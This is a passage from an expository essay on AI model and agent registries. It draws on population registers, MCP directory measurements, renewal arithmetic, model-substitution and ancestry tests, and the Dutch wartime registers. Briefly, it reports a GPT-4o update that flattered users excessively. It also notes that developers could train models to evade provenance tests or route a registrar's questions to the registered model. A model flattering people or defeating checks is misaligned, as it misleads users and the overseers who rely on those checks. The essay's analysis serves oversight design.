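The statisticians drop Jaan two years after he left, but a single dental visit puts him back on the list. If he had gone to the dentist in Tallinn every summer from the start, his index would have stayed at 1 permanently. Weighting is the main protection against this. If many emigrants kept seeing dentists in Estonia, dental visits would distinguish residents from non-residents less well and would be given less weight. At a weight of 0.5, Jaan's yearly visits would keep him on the list for only four years after 2024. Maasing and colleagues estimate that chance errors misclassify fewer than 700 people, but that estimate doesn't include errors caused by emigrants who still see a dentist in Estonia.

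According to Statistics Estonia's *Identifying permanent residence in the Population and Housing Census* (2021), the office uses the index to correct its count of residents, but doesn't change anyone's registered address or send them a message. Only about 80 percent of people live where they are registered. Some parents register at a friend's flat to get a child into a better school, and others do it for free public transport or a cheaper ferry ticket. Local authorities often allow this because they want as many residents as possible.

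### Why daily use keeps a register accurate

The UN Statistics Division recommends using a register continuously and intensively for administration to keep it accurate, because people who use the data every day come across the errors. For example, a tax bill comes back from an address where nobody knows the taxpayer, or a clinic invites a child for a vaccination and learns that the family moved to Spain. If the office that finds the error reports it, the registrar can correct the record even though the emigrant never reported leaving.

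Japan's family registers did not get this kind of use. Families mostly need them when someone marries, inherits or applies for a passport, so no office had reason to check on a person born in 1860. Germany's national register of foreigners usually lists the local authority that holds a person's address, not the address itself. An official evaluation found that the addresses the register does contain were consistently out of date.

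But daily use only removes errors that inconvenience somebody. Others last because everyone who knows about them benefits, as with the Tokyo family, who drew a pension on a dead man's entry, and the Estonian parents, who got their school place.

An AI registry would get regular corrections if banks, shops and cloud companies consulted it before dealing with an agent. If developers filled it in once and officials looked at it only after an accident, its errors would be more likely to go unnoticed, as they have in Japan's family registers.

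### Dead entries in agent directories

Official AI registries are too new for anyone to have measured their over-coverage. Researchers have measured it in private directories, mainly the MCP Registry. That registry lists tools for agents rather than agents, but tool publishers have as little reason to withdraw an entry later as people who register agents do.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, drew 1,000 random entries with a web address that the registry marked as active. They contacted each address on 24 October 2026 and again a month later. The number they couldn't reach rose from 40 to 119, but one failing host accounted for 47 of the November failures. Without that host the number rose to 72, an increase of about 3 percent of the sample. Between the two dates 86 entries stopped giving a readable answer, and the registry still listed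 the same address for 78 of them. Some of these servers may have been down only for the day, since Wang and colleagues tried each one briefly.

Tools that people install on their own computers did much worse. In August 2026, Afsar tried to start 400 randomly chosen packages, again all marked as active (*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, 2026). Of these, 48.8 percent worked, 13.3 percent needed a password or key, and 37.5 percent never started. Afsar tried each package once, so a few may have failed by chance. The test was also stricter than that of Wang and colleagues, who counted a server as reachable even if it responded only with a refusal.

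Older figures are no better. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* that 8,656 of 17,630 entries (49 percent) in six marketplaces were valid. Sohail (2026) reports in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* that 20 of the 29 remote servers in the official registry in June 2025 accepted a connection, as did 56 of 150 on Smithery, a commercial directory.

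The registry is also growing so fast that new entries hide the ones that no longer work. It increased by almost half, from 16,548 servers to 24,135, in the 39 days before 22 August 2026. The total would look much the same if a third of the older entries had stopped working.

Most entries for agents on blockchains never worked. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers 173,473 registrations under the ERC-8004 standard on three blockchains up to May 2026. An entry is supposed to link to a file that describes the agent, but the paper reports that 53 percent of entries on Ethereum, 37 percent on Base and 9 percent on BNB Smart Chain never had a link. Only 3 percent of entries on Ethereum, 15 percent on Base and 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain had a valid file that listed a service. Among the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, only 72 had details that a computer could read, according to *A dataset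 of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026).

Owners who left the link blank and filled it in later nearly always did so within a day (92 percent of cases on Ethereum). A registrar could therefore delete blank entries after a month and lose hardly any real agents. The rule would be easy to apply and has a precedent in Sweden, where parents have three months to supply a baby's name.

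### The same entry for a different thing

An entry can also go out of date while the thing it describes is still running. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared successive versions of 8,900 MCP Registry entries and found that 40.6 percent had kept the same name while their description or destination changed. Many of these changes were probably harmless edits. But 370 entries, or 4.2 percent, had moved to a different host. The protocol doesn't notify users who have already installed the tool, so a user who had checked the old host would be sending her data to a new one.

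Servers that had changed silently also had about three times the odds of a serious security warning from Kraishan's scanner. A manual check confirmed only 56 percent of the scanner's warnings, so this result justifies a closer look at such servers but doesn't prove that they are dangerous. The registry doesn't record what each tool does, so a publisher can change a tool's behaviour without changing the entry. Of the 17,190 entries that linked to source code on GitHub, 2,548 linked to a page that no longer exists.

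Most publishers rarely update their entries. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed 19,099 servers for 89 days and found, as Afsar reports, that only 8.6 percent ever rewrote their descriptions. The most active 5 percent of servers accounted for 61 percent of all changes. A registrar therefore can't tell from an unchanged entry whether the tool still works well or its publisher has abandoned it.

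Models also change while keeping the same name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, without advance notice, and withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter people excessively. A registry entry for "GPT-4o" would have stayed correct throughout but would not have recorded the update or its withdrawal. The 20 percent rule that McKernon and colleagues proposed for new versions would not have captured them either.

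Corrections also take time to reach users. Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* that applications download the MCP Registry's data and serve their own users from the copy. If the registrar deletes a dangerous entry on Monday, an application that refreshes its copy on Fridays will keep recommending it until Friday.

### Making owners renew

The usual remedy for dead entries is to have entries expire. New York's statements last two years, McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm their entries twice a year, and Mari's mandate to her tax agent ends automatically on 30 April.

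Suppose a registry opens with 1,000 agents and adds no more. Each month 10 percent of the remaining agents retire, and owners report 30 percent of the retirements. After a year, 282 agents are still running (1,000 × 0.9¹²). Owners have reported 215 of the 718 retirements, so the registry still lists 785 agents, 64 percent of which have retired.

Now suppose owners must renew every three months, and the registrar removes any entry that nobody renews. After the renewal at month nine, the register lists exactly the 387 agents still running. Over the next three months, 105 of these retire and owners report about 31 of them, which leaves 356 entries just before the next renewal, including 74 for retired agents. The renewal then removes those 74, leaving 282.

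Requiring renewal also removes agents from the registry that are still running, because some owners forget to renew. The last column below shows how many running agents would be missing after a year if 5 percent of owners missed each renewal and never registered again.

| Owners renew | Entries just before month 12 ends | Share of them dead | Renewals due in the year | Live agents missing after a year |
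|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 785 | 64% | 0 | 0 |
| Once a year | 785 | 64% | 282 | 14 |
| Every six months | 457 | 38% | 814 | 28 |
| Every three months | 356 | 21% | 1,930 | 52 |
| Every month | 304 | 7% | 6,458 | 130 |

Monthly renewal almost eliminates over-coverage, but it leaves out nearly half of the live agents, which is worse for most purposes. The best interval depends on how quickly agents retire, which nobody knows. Judging by the MCP figures from October and November, about 3 percent of tools with a web address seem to retire each month. But Afsar cites a security audit in which 41.6 percent of the servers found on the open internet had disappeared within three days.

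Honest owners do the work of renewing, since the owner of a dead agent does nothing. If a renewal takes ten minutes, the quarterly schedule takes about 320 hours a year in this example, more than an hour for each agent that survives. A company with a compliance department won't notice the extra work, but a student with four small agents may decide not to register the next one. Requiring renewal too often will therefore also discourage registration.

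A missed renewal does far more harm if buyers must refuse unregistered models and agents, as Hadfield proposes. A small developer whose reminder went to a former employee's inbox could lose all its customers at once. The registrar can reduce this risk by sending reminders to two contacts and marking a late entry as "renewal overdue" for a month or two before removing it.

Software could also renew entries automatically, as websites already do with the certificates behind the browser's padlock, some of which last only 90 days. This would take almost no effort, but a program that renews its own entry shows only that it is running, not that its owner remembers it exists.

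### Signs of life for an agent

A registrar could ask less of owners if she checked for herself whether their agents were still running. The simplest way is to have each agent send a regular signal, which engineers call a heartbeat. Under *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard, each agent commits to sending a signal at a set interval. If nothing arrives for two and a half intervals, the server receiving the signals marks the agent as unreachable, and after about a day without a signal it may treat the agent as offline. The server has to update the status itself because a crashed agent can't report the crash.

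Heartbeats have the same weakness as Norwegian holiday pay. After a company closes, its booking agent might keep running on a rented server until somebody stops paying the bill. The agent would send normal heartbeats the whole time, with nobody to answer for what it did. An entry that links an agent to a person can go out of date when either one is gone, so the registrar needs evidence about both.

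A registry can easily get evidence about an agent's owner if it shares identifiers with other registers. An Estonian agent code would be bound to its owner's personal code, so the state could suspend the agent on the day the owner's death reaches the population register. A registry of companies' agents could do the same when the company register records a dissolution. This would require no renewals and no signal from the agent.

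The best signs that an agent itself is still in use are its dealings with others, such as a login at the tax board, a payment through a bank or a paid bill for computing power. Estonia's method of weighting signs would work here. The registrar would compare how often each sign appears among agents she knows are in use and among agents she knows are abandoned. If abandoned agents send heartbeats as often as agents in use, heartbeats would get a weight of zero. But the registrar would need legal access to the banks' and platforms' records, and would learn a good deal about what people use their agents for.

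Inactivity also means different things for different agents. Mari's tax agent works only in March and April. If the registrar applied Estonia's rule with months in place of years, it would remove the agent after two inactive months, and Mari would have to register it again every spring. It would be better to mark the agent as dormant and reactivate it at its next login. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry with states of this kind. An agent could be active, deprecated, retired or revoked, each with a date and a reason, and searches would by default leave out agents that users should avoid. The registry would record each change in a permanent log without erasing the old state, so an investigator could still find out who was responsible for an agent retired last year.

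Open-weight models need yet another rule, because people can keep using them after the developer stops maintaining them. If the developer goes bankrupt and the model's entry lapses, thousands of companies may still be running copies, and removing the entry would leave them with nowhere to look the model up. The registrar should keep the entry and note the date when maintenance stopped.

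## What it costs to check an entry

Removing dead entries doesn't make the remaining ones true. A developer can renew its entry on time and still give a false figure for training compute, or sell a different model from the one it registered. A registrar can look for such errors. Some checks take almost no effort, but others take an expert several days.

Population registrars use four grades of checking, and each misses different errors.

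| Grade | Example | What the registrar pays for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared | An emigrant tells the Swedish Tax Agency that she is leaving | Reading the form | Lies, mistakes and anything nobody reports |
| Vouched for by a third party | A midwife or doctor notifies a birth | Very little, since the professional does the work | Events with no professional present, and careless or dishonest witnesses |
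| Matched against other records | Estonia looks for residents in prescription and dental records | A computer system and legal access, then almost nothing per person | Errors in both records, and people who are in neither |
| Inspected | Tokyo police discover that a man recorded as 111 is dead | An official's time for each entry | Later changes, and whatever the inspector can't see |

Matching entries against another office's records costs most at the start. Once the two offices' computers can exchange records, checking a million people costs little more than checking a thousand, whereas the cost of inspections rises in proportion to their number. A registrar can also make the person registering pay for a better check, as Sweden does when a baby is born at home without a midwife.

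### The Social Security number file

The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays state pensions, had issued about 531 million Social Security numbers by March 2023. For each number, it records the holder's date of birth and, if it learns of the death, the date of death. Banks and other government agencies use a list of deaths drawn from these records to spot people using a dead person's number.

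The agency's auditors became interested in the file after learning that a man had opened bank accounts with several Social Security numbers. Two of the numbers belonged to people born in 1886 and 1893, and neither person had a recorded death. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Numberholders Age 112 or Older Who Did Not Have a Death Entry* (2015), the file listed about 6.5 million people aged 112 or over with no recorded death. Only 35 living people in the world were known to have reached that age.

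*Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023), a follow-up audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, found 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier with no recorded death. The Census Bureau estimated that about 86,000 people aged 100 or over lived in the country. The audit's total was roughly triple the 2015 count because the auditors had lowered the age limit and their 2015 data had accidentally left out many records.

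Matching could have corrected only about a sixth of these records. For around 3 million people, the death was already recorded in another file, usually one of the agency's own. About 1.7 million of them had received two numbers, and staff had entered the death under only one. About 15.8 million people had no death recorded in any file the auditors tried, probably because they died before electronic reporting began. The auditors inferred from these people's ages and lack of recent pensions or earnings that they were dead, but could not get a date of death this way.

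In 2015 the agency estimated that marking the very old as presumed dead would take 39 to 54 years of staff time and cost $5.5 million to $9.7 million, or $0.85 to $1.49 for each of the 6.5 million records. Investigating each record for an hour would have taken about 3,600 years of staff time.

The agency declined to do the work. Its officials said it would be costly, bring the agency little benefit and largely duplicate information that users of the data already had. They thought they would need a new regulation first. They also worried that marking living people as dead could publish those people's personal details. In 2023 they added that correcting the records of people who received no money would take staff away from running the pension system. Banks and others who relied on the data could decide for themselves to presume that very old people were dead.

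The agency had a good case on pensions, because it was paying only about 44,000 of the 18.9 million people, and some of those were presumably alive. But its auditors pointed out that a bank may not know the true date of birth behind a number, so it can't easily presume that the holder is dead. Between 2016 and 2020, employers and individuals reported $8.5 billion in earnings under 139,211 of the 18.9 million people's numbers, and one number appeared on 405 wage reports. The agency set the earnings aside, mainly because the names didn't match, but did not investigate them as possible misuse of a dead person's number.

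An AI registrar will also be tempted to skip checks, because she pays for each one while most of the benefit goes to buyers and victims. New York makes registered developers cover its office's costs, which is one way to fund the checks.

#### How people misread the gap

In February 2025 Elon Musk, then an adviser to President Trump, said that a quick look at Social Security data had found people aged 150. He later posted a table showing nearly 21 million people over 99 with no recorded death. Trump told reporters that "maybe millions" of them were being paid, which would be "a massive fraud".

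FactCheck.org, in *Trump, Musk Exaggerate Scale of Improper Social Security Payments to the Dead*, compared these claims with the payment figures. The Social Security Administration paid 89,106 people aged 99 or over in December 2024, when roughly 100,000 living Americans were aged 100 or over. FactCheck.org thought the number of dead people still being paid was probably in the thousands. Fortune (2025) reported that improper payments of all kinds made up less than 1 percent of benefits between 2015 and 2022, and that most were overpayments to living people.

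Musk and Trump had treated a missing date of death as evidence that someone was collecting a pension. The blank showed only that the agency had not recorded a death. Somebody will probably make the same mistake with an AI registry, for example by treating every entry without a withdrawal date as a model in use.

The agency then did much of the work it had refused to do. In March 2025, officials marked as dead about 7 million people listed as aged 120 or over within three weeks, according to Fox Business' *Social Security conducting 'major' records cleanup*. By October 2026 the agency had added 17 million dates of death from its own systems and State Department data, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (2026). The announcement did not include the cost. A fast clean-up also risks marking living people as dead, and they can then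 lose a pension or a bank account.

### Fingerprints and security chips

When India began issuing Aadhaar identity numbers in 2010, many residents had no reliable documents, so officials couldn't depend on matching. Instead, they took each person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph, and software compared them with those of everyone already enrolled, to stop anyone from getting two numbers. The programme cost a little over a dollar a person.

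The identification authority published error rates in 2012, when the database held 84 million people. The software wrongly flagged 0.057 percent of new applicants as duplicates and missed 0.035 percent of real duplicates. False alarms become more common as the database grows, because the software compares each newcomer with more people. If the false alarm rate had risen in proportion to the size of the database, it would have reached about 0.8 percent at 1.2 billion people, and staff would have had to review far more cases.

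These are very good results, but they concern only whether a person has enrolled before. The name and address come from documents or from someone who vouches for the applicant, and a fingerprint taken in 2011 doesn't show that its owner is still alive.

Agents have no fingerprints, but some of the computers they run on have a rough equivalent. Many PCs contain a security chip that holds a secret key and a certificate from its manufacturer. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes using such chips, or portable security keys, to limit how many identities one person can create. Drake submitted the design to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards but has not adopted this one. Drake is affiliated with 1id.com, which already has a version of the system, so the proposal comes from an interested party.

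At the design's two strongest levels, the registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate for a device and ties that device to one agent identity. The device can never back another identity, even after the first retires. A fraudster who wants a thousand false identities therefore needs a thousand devices, which would cost $25,000 at $25 per security key. A thousand entries in a registry that accepts anyone cost almost nothing. Even a much smaller charge would probably have discouraged most of the empty entries on the blockchain registries.

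The chip also protects the key from copying, which partly answers Cybernetica's warning that agents lack a credential as strong as an ID card. But many agents run on rented cloud computers and have no device of their own. Drake's design gives these agents a weaker level, and gives agents that rely on software alone an even weaker one. A shop that accepts only the strongest levels will turn away many honest agents, but it loses the protection if it accepts every level. A criminal who controls a thousand hacked PCs might also be able to use their chips.

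The design shows that two identities use different devices but not who owns either. It doesn't require an agent to have a human operator, and no official can revoke an identity. Estonia's agent code can be traced to a person, but it doesn't show how many agents that person runs.

### Three fields and their price

The responsible company is the cheapest field to check in a model's entry. McKernon and colleagues' form already has a field for a company or tax number, which a computer can match with the company register in seconds. This would catch invented and dissolved companies, but not a fraudster who enters the number of a real company unconnected to the model. A letter to the company's official address, asking a director to confirm the entry, would catch most of those for the cost of postage. A real company with no money and a hidden owner would pass both checks.

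Training compute is harder to check because only the developer has the full record. A cloud company can confirm part of it by reporting how many chips the developer rented and for how long. If a developer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each can perform up to 2 × 10^15 operations a second, the chips can perform at most about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time. Chips rarely run at full speed, though. At 40 percent of the maximum, the total is about 6 × 10^25, and at 70 percent it is about 1.1 × 10^26.

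A threshold of 10^26 falls between the two, so the rental record alone can't show whether this developer had to register. An inspector would also need the developer's training logs and someone who could interpret them. The rental record would still expose a developer that claimed 10^24, because nobody rents that many chips to run them at under 1 percent of their speed. A registrar could therefore check every entry against rental records cheaply and inspect only developers close to the threshold.

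Checking test results costs even more. The registrar can accept the developer's figures, ask an outside laboratory to vouch for them, or repeat the test. Repeating the test requires access to the model, computing power and staff who know how the developer ran the original. Even two runs done honestly can give different scores. If a model answers 80 percent of a large pool of questions correctly, its scores on two random sets of 200 questions will differ by more than four percentage points about a third of the time. A registrar who treated every such gap as evidence of a false entry would accuse many honest developers.

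Repeating a test also checks only the results the developer reported. If the developer ran ten tests and registered the best three results, all three might be accurate, and repeating those tests would not reveal the other seven.

### Is the deployed model the registered one?

The most expensive check is whether customers are using the registered model, because the answer can change the next day. If anyone can download the model's weights, the registrar can record a hash, a short code calculated from the file. Any change to the file produces a different hash. This check costs little, but a harmless quantized copy will fail it just as a dangerous variant would.

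Most customers never see the file, because they send requests to a company's computers and get text back. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists other models the company might use to answer, on purpose or by accident: a smaller model from the same family, a less precise copy, a fine-tuned variant or an unrelated model. A company that did this on purpose would usually be trying to save money. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 unofficial services that claimed to provide well-known models, and 11 of them failed a check of the model's identity.

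*API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, tests whether a provider swaps the model on only some requests. The tester sends 200 requests, then uses a copy of the claimed model to measure how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising. The method adjusts for this shift, counts the answers that still stand out, and compares that number with the number honest settings produce.

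The 200 requests cost less than $0.16, plus a few minutes on one AI chip. On 26 honest services, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9 percent. The researchers also simulated providers that answered one request in ten with a substitute model. The method caught at least 69 percent of these in 13 of 16 settings. It caught none in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform.

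The method also needs the claimed model's weights. A registrar could use it on open models, but for a closed model she would have to persuade the developer to lend her a copy. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors of commercial services typically see only the customer interface.

#### Testing a model's ancestry

A different group of tests looks for a model's parent. They could help a registrar find fine-tuned derivatives whose makers left the parent's name blank. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, start from the observation that fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's habits in place. Their test works as follows:

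1. The tester writes thousands of short, random prompts and avoids any with an obvious continuation. Nearly every model will complete "To be or not to" with "be", so that prompt is useless.
2. She gives each prompt to the suspect model and to the possible parent, and counts how often both produce the same next token.
3. She repeats the count with several control models that are not the suspect's parents.
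4. She concludes that the suspect descends from the possible parent only if the two agree significantly more often than the suspect agrees with any control.

Suppose the suspect and the possible parent agree on 1,350 of 3,000 prompts (45 percent), while the suspect and the closest control agree on 900 (30 percent). The gap is 15 percentage points with a standard error of 1.25, or 12 standard errors, so chance can't plausibly explain it. With 40 prompts, the same percentages would mean 18 agreements against 12, a gap of only 1.4 standard errors, which is too small to rule out chance.

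Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 small models. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95 percent of the parents it named were correct, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the true pairs. They got similar results with 500 prompts chosen because known models disagree on them. Most services charge very little for this, but some models cost over $1 a query, so even the 500-prompt test would cost more than $500.

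Using more prompts turned up more true pairs but also more false ones, because the test began to detect models that were alike for other reasons, such as similar training data. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four random controls from a varied collection, fewer than 10 percent of the parents the test identified were correct. A registrar testing a medical model would need other medical models as controls, or she would mistake similarities that come from the shared subject for signs of a shared parent.

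Later researchers disagree about how well this test works. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, ran it on 160 true pairs and 2,400 false ones and found 91 percent of the true pairs with one false alarm. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, report that it found only 19.4 percent of related pairs in their collection at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Much of the difference probably comes from how they formatted the prompts. Zhang and colleagues prompted many suspect models through the chat format that customers use, which changes the wording of answers. When they removed this formatting for every model, the best of the older tests found 81.6 percent of related pairs.

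Their own test looks for shared mistakes, as a teacher might to catch copying. Two pupils who make the same unusual mistakes have probably shared their work, which matching right answers would not show. The test uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the parent model consistently gets wrong, even when the tester reorders the options, and that an unrelated model seldom gets wrong in the same way. It detected 87.8 percent of related pairs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others. Choosing the questions took four and a half minutes, and checking a suspect model then took 38 seconds.

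Even a 1 percent false alarm rate is a problem when few of the models tested descend from the faulty base. Suppose a registrar tests 10,000 models and 200 of them do. The test would correctly flag about 176 of those and wrongly flag 98 others, so more than a third of the flags would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues say their scores should not be the sole basis for enforcement, but a registrar could still use them to decide which developers to ask for training records.

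Both tests rely on nobody trying to beat them. The 40 questions came from a public collection, so a developer could train its model to answer that collection differently. A registrar could make evasion harder by writing her own questions and keeping them secret.

The same idea could help with closed models. When a developer registered a model, the registrar could choose the 40 questions with its help and keep the recorded answers. She could later ask the public service the same questions and compare the answers, without holding the weights. This check would not distinguish a model from fine-tuned versions of it, and a developer that recognised her questions could route them to the registered model.

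These tests can show that two models are related, but not which came first. When all the weights are available, Li and colleagues found a way to tell by comparing the two models with a third from the same family. Suppose each model is a point on a map, with the parent at the origin, one child 3 km east and another 4 km north. From the parent, the directions to the two children are at right angles. From the eastern child, the parent is due west and the sibling is to the north-west, so the two directions partly overlap. The parent is therefore likely to be the model from which the directions to the other two overlap least.

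Real models have billions of dimensions instead of two, but the pattern holds. Across 176 models, the method picked out the parent in 95.3 percent of parent-child decisions. The evaluation took about eight hours on one AI chip. The correct answers came from the model makers' statements on Hugging Face, so the test can't be more reliable than they are.

### Sixty entries at random

A registrar who can't inspect every entry can still estimate how many are false from a random sample. If 5 percent are false, the chance that 60 randomly chosen entries are all true is 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent, so inspecting 60 gives her about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. A sample of 60 works almost as well for a million entries as for a thousand.

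| Share of entries that are false | Chance that 60 inspections find at least one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |

If an inspection costs $5,000, inspecting a sample of 60 entries costs $300,000, and inspecting all the entries in a registry of 10,000 costs $50 million. The records of the 18.9 million very old people made up 3.6 percent of all Social Security numbers, so a random sample of 60 records would have had an 89 percent chance of including at least one of them.

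Sixty checks that find no false entries would suggest that fewer than about 5 percent of entries are false, though some still could be. This assumes that the inspector recognises every false entry she checks. If she misses half of them, her chance of finding at least one when 5 percent of entries are false falls from about 95 percent to 78 percent. Checking a sample from the register also can't reveal models that were never registered.

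Random inspection is also a weak deterrent. In a registry of 10,000 entries, each has a 0.6 percent chance of being in the sample. If a developer gains $10,000 by lying, the fine would have to be nearly $1.7 million for lying to lose money on average. The registrar should therefore use the random sample to measure the error rate, and direct the rest of her inspections to entries that matching or an ancestry test has given her reason to doubt.

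### When people read a listing as approval

Many people will notice only that a model is on an official list, however well the registrar checks it. *Dutch Comfort* (Cath and Jansen, 2021) raised this kind of problem with the AI registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had praised the registers for helping to make AI a normal public utility, but Cath and Jansen thought that making AI normal in this way was the danger.

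In 2021 the two registers had eight entries in total. Amsterdam's covered parking control, sorting complaints about public spaces, and spotting illegal holiday lets. Neither register included police or welfare systems, even though the Dutch government had fallen that year over a scandal in which the tax office, relying partly on automated systems, wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. Because the registers were voluntary, officials could leave out controversial systems. A resident who browsed the register would see only a few harmless tools and might conclude that the city's use of AI was harmless.

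A compulsory registry partly addresses this objection, because the law, rather than the official, decides what goes on the list. The EU's high-risk database covers law enforcement and migration, but the AI Act as adopted in 2024 puts those entries in a section the public can't read.

Even if the list were complete, a developer could advertise its model as "government registered", and customers could take that to mean safe. McKernon and colleagues' public search would make this worse, because it would show only whether a model was registered. A better search would show how and when the registrar checked each field. An entry might read "company: matched with the company register, March 2027" and "training compute: stated by the developer, not checked". This would cost almost nothing, since the registrar needs that information anyway.

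Such labels would help a bank's compliance department more than someone choosing a chatbot, who will probably never open the entry. A ban on misleading advertising would help the chatbot user more. American law forbids registered investment advisers to suggest that the government has approved them, and the law governing an AI registry could include the same rule. It would be cheap to enforce, because a developer who wants customers to believe such a claim has to make it in public.

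## Uses beyond the original purpose

Repurposing a register means using it for something other than what its keeper collected the data for. Statisticians do it when they take a census from tax records, and police do it when they look up a suspect's address. Historians most often cite the example of the Netherlands, where towns had kept population registers since 1850 and German officials used them during the Second World War to find Jews.

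### The Dutch registers under occupation

From 1938 every Dutch municipality kept a separate card in a uniform format for each resident, and residents had to report changes of address. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) reports that the head of the national statistics office wrote that year that the system would follow each person "from cradle to grave". The cards recorded religion, so a clerk could see who belonged to a Jewish congregation.

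The occupiers defined Jews by their grandparents, though, and the cards didn't list grandparents. *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden* (Tammes, 2009) describes how J. L. Lentz, the Dutch official who supervised the registers, talked the Germans out of compiling a list from the cards by telling them it would take years to trace everyone's ancestry through older records. In January 1941 they instead ordered anyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to fill in a form at the town hall, under rules that Lentz drafted.

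By 3 May all but 12 of the country's 1,050 municipalities had replied. About 160,800 people registered, and officials classed 140,001 of them as full Jews. Hardly anyone refused. One reason, Tammes writes, is that many people assumed officials could easily find the same facts in existing records. So the old registers may have helped make the new one more complete even where officials didn't consult them.

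Clerks marked each Jewish resident's register card with a J and fixed a small clip to the top so they could find it quickly. The identity card that every resident had to carry from the summer of 1941 also showed the classification. In 1942 the German police demanded new lists with exact addresses, and the deportations began in July. Most Jews received a summons at their registered address or were taken from it by police.

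The statistics also did harm. In 1941, 18,886 Jews reported a non-Jewish spouse. Lentz's office doubted the figure, so when the Germans exempted mixed couples from deportation, they made everyone claim again. By the end of November 1942, only about 9,500 had done so. Some of the others had misunderstood the 1941 form, but Tammes thinks fewer people might have died if the office had been less sceptical of its own total.

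### Whether the registers raised the death toll

About 73 percent of Dutch Jews died in the Holocaust, compared with 40 percent of Jews in Belgium and 25 percent in France. Seltzer and Anderson think the Dutch registers and identity cards played an important role. They add that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and they think the best explanation is that refugees avoided registering.

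Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, doubts that the registers can explain so much. He and Tammes calculated survival rates for 306 municipalities by comparing wartime lists of Jewish residents with a book naming the dead. In Enschede 52.1 percent survived, in Amsterdam 25.3 percent and in Winschoten 12.1 percent, although all three had registered Jews in the same way. Survival was lower where more of the local police were pro-German. Croes also found no national difference in survival between Dutch and German Jews, which weakens the argument about refugees, though Jews of other nationalities survived at higher rates.

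The local survival rates are approximate. The University of Groningen (2023) reported that in five municipalities in Groningen province, a third fewer Jews had survived than historians had thought. But errors of that size are unlikely to explain the wide gap between Enschede and Winschoten.

The local differences show that registration alone did not determine whether people survived. They can't show that the registers made no difference, because registers used everywhere could have lowered survival in every town without changing the gaps between towns. Suppose they lowered survival by 15 percentage points in every town. Without them, about 67 percent would have survived in Enschede and 27 percent in Winschoten, and the gap would still be 40 points. Measuring the effect of the registers requires a comparison with places that had none.

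Tammes compared 21 countries and areas by whether officials registered Jews before the deportations and killings, did so late or only in part, or never did so. The share of Jews killed rose by 10.6 percentage points with each step away from full registration, the opposite of what one would expect if registers had been essential. The result is not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a slope that steep about one time in five. In the Baltic states, Ukraine and Belarus, killing squads shot most of the Jews in or near their home towns, often with the help of local collaborators.

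Mass murder therefore didn't need a register, but the comparison combines two methods of killing. In the Netherlands the Germans wanted to deport people quietly by train, so they needed names and addresses. Denmark was the only country in north-western Europe where nobody registered the Jews. Before the arrests planned for 1943, Germans raided the Jewish community's offices for names but found little, because its board had moved the papers to public archives. About 7,200 of Denmark's 8,000 Jews escaped to Sweden, although a leaked warning and a short sea crossing probably mattered more than the lack of a list.

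Belgium's experience makes it harder to blame the Dutch registers for the deaths of Dutch Jews. Belgium also registered its Jews, with every municipality taking part, yet a far larger share of them survived. Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*, explain the difference mainly by who controlled the deportations. In the Netherlands the German police ran them almost alone and relied on deception, such as granting tens of thousands of temporary exemptions that they later withdrew. Networks that hid people also formed later in the Netherlands than in Belgium.

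Even so, Tammes concludes that the registers seem to account for part of the high Dutch death toll, because the police worked from addresses that clerks kept up to date. The evidence probably doesn't support a stronger claim. The registers made a determined police force more efficient, but nobody can say how many deaths they added.

### The attack on the Amsterdam register

One Dutch resistance group made false identity cards, which officials could expose by comparing them with the population register. On the evening of 27 March 1943, nine of its members dressed as police officers and overpowered the guards at the Amsterdam registry. They emptied the filing cabinets onto the floor, poured flammable liquid over the papers and set off explosives.

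Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam* reports that only 15 percent of the data was completely lost. But clerks couldn't use the archive for a long time, and civil servants in contact with the resistance used the disorder to insert false entries. These may have helped more than the fire, since a false identity card would pass a check if it matched an entry in the register. Somebody betrayed the group, and that July, a year after the deportations began, the Germans shot almost all the attackers and their helpers.

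### Counting by the block

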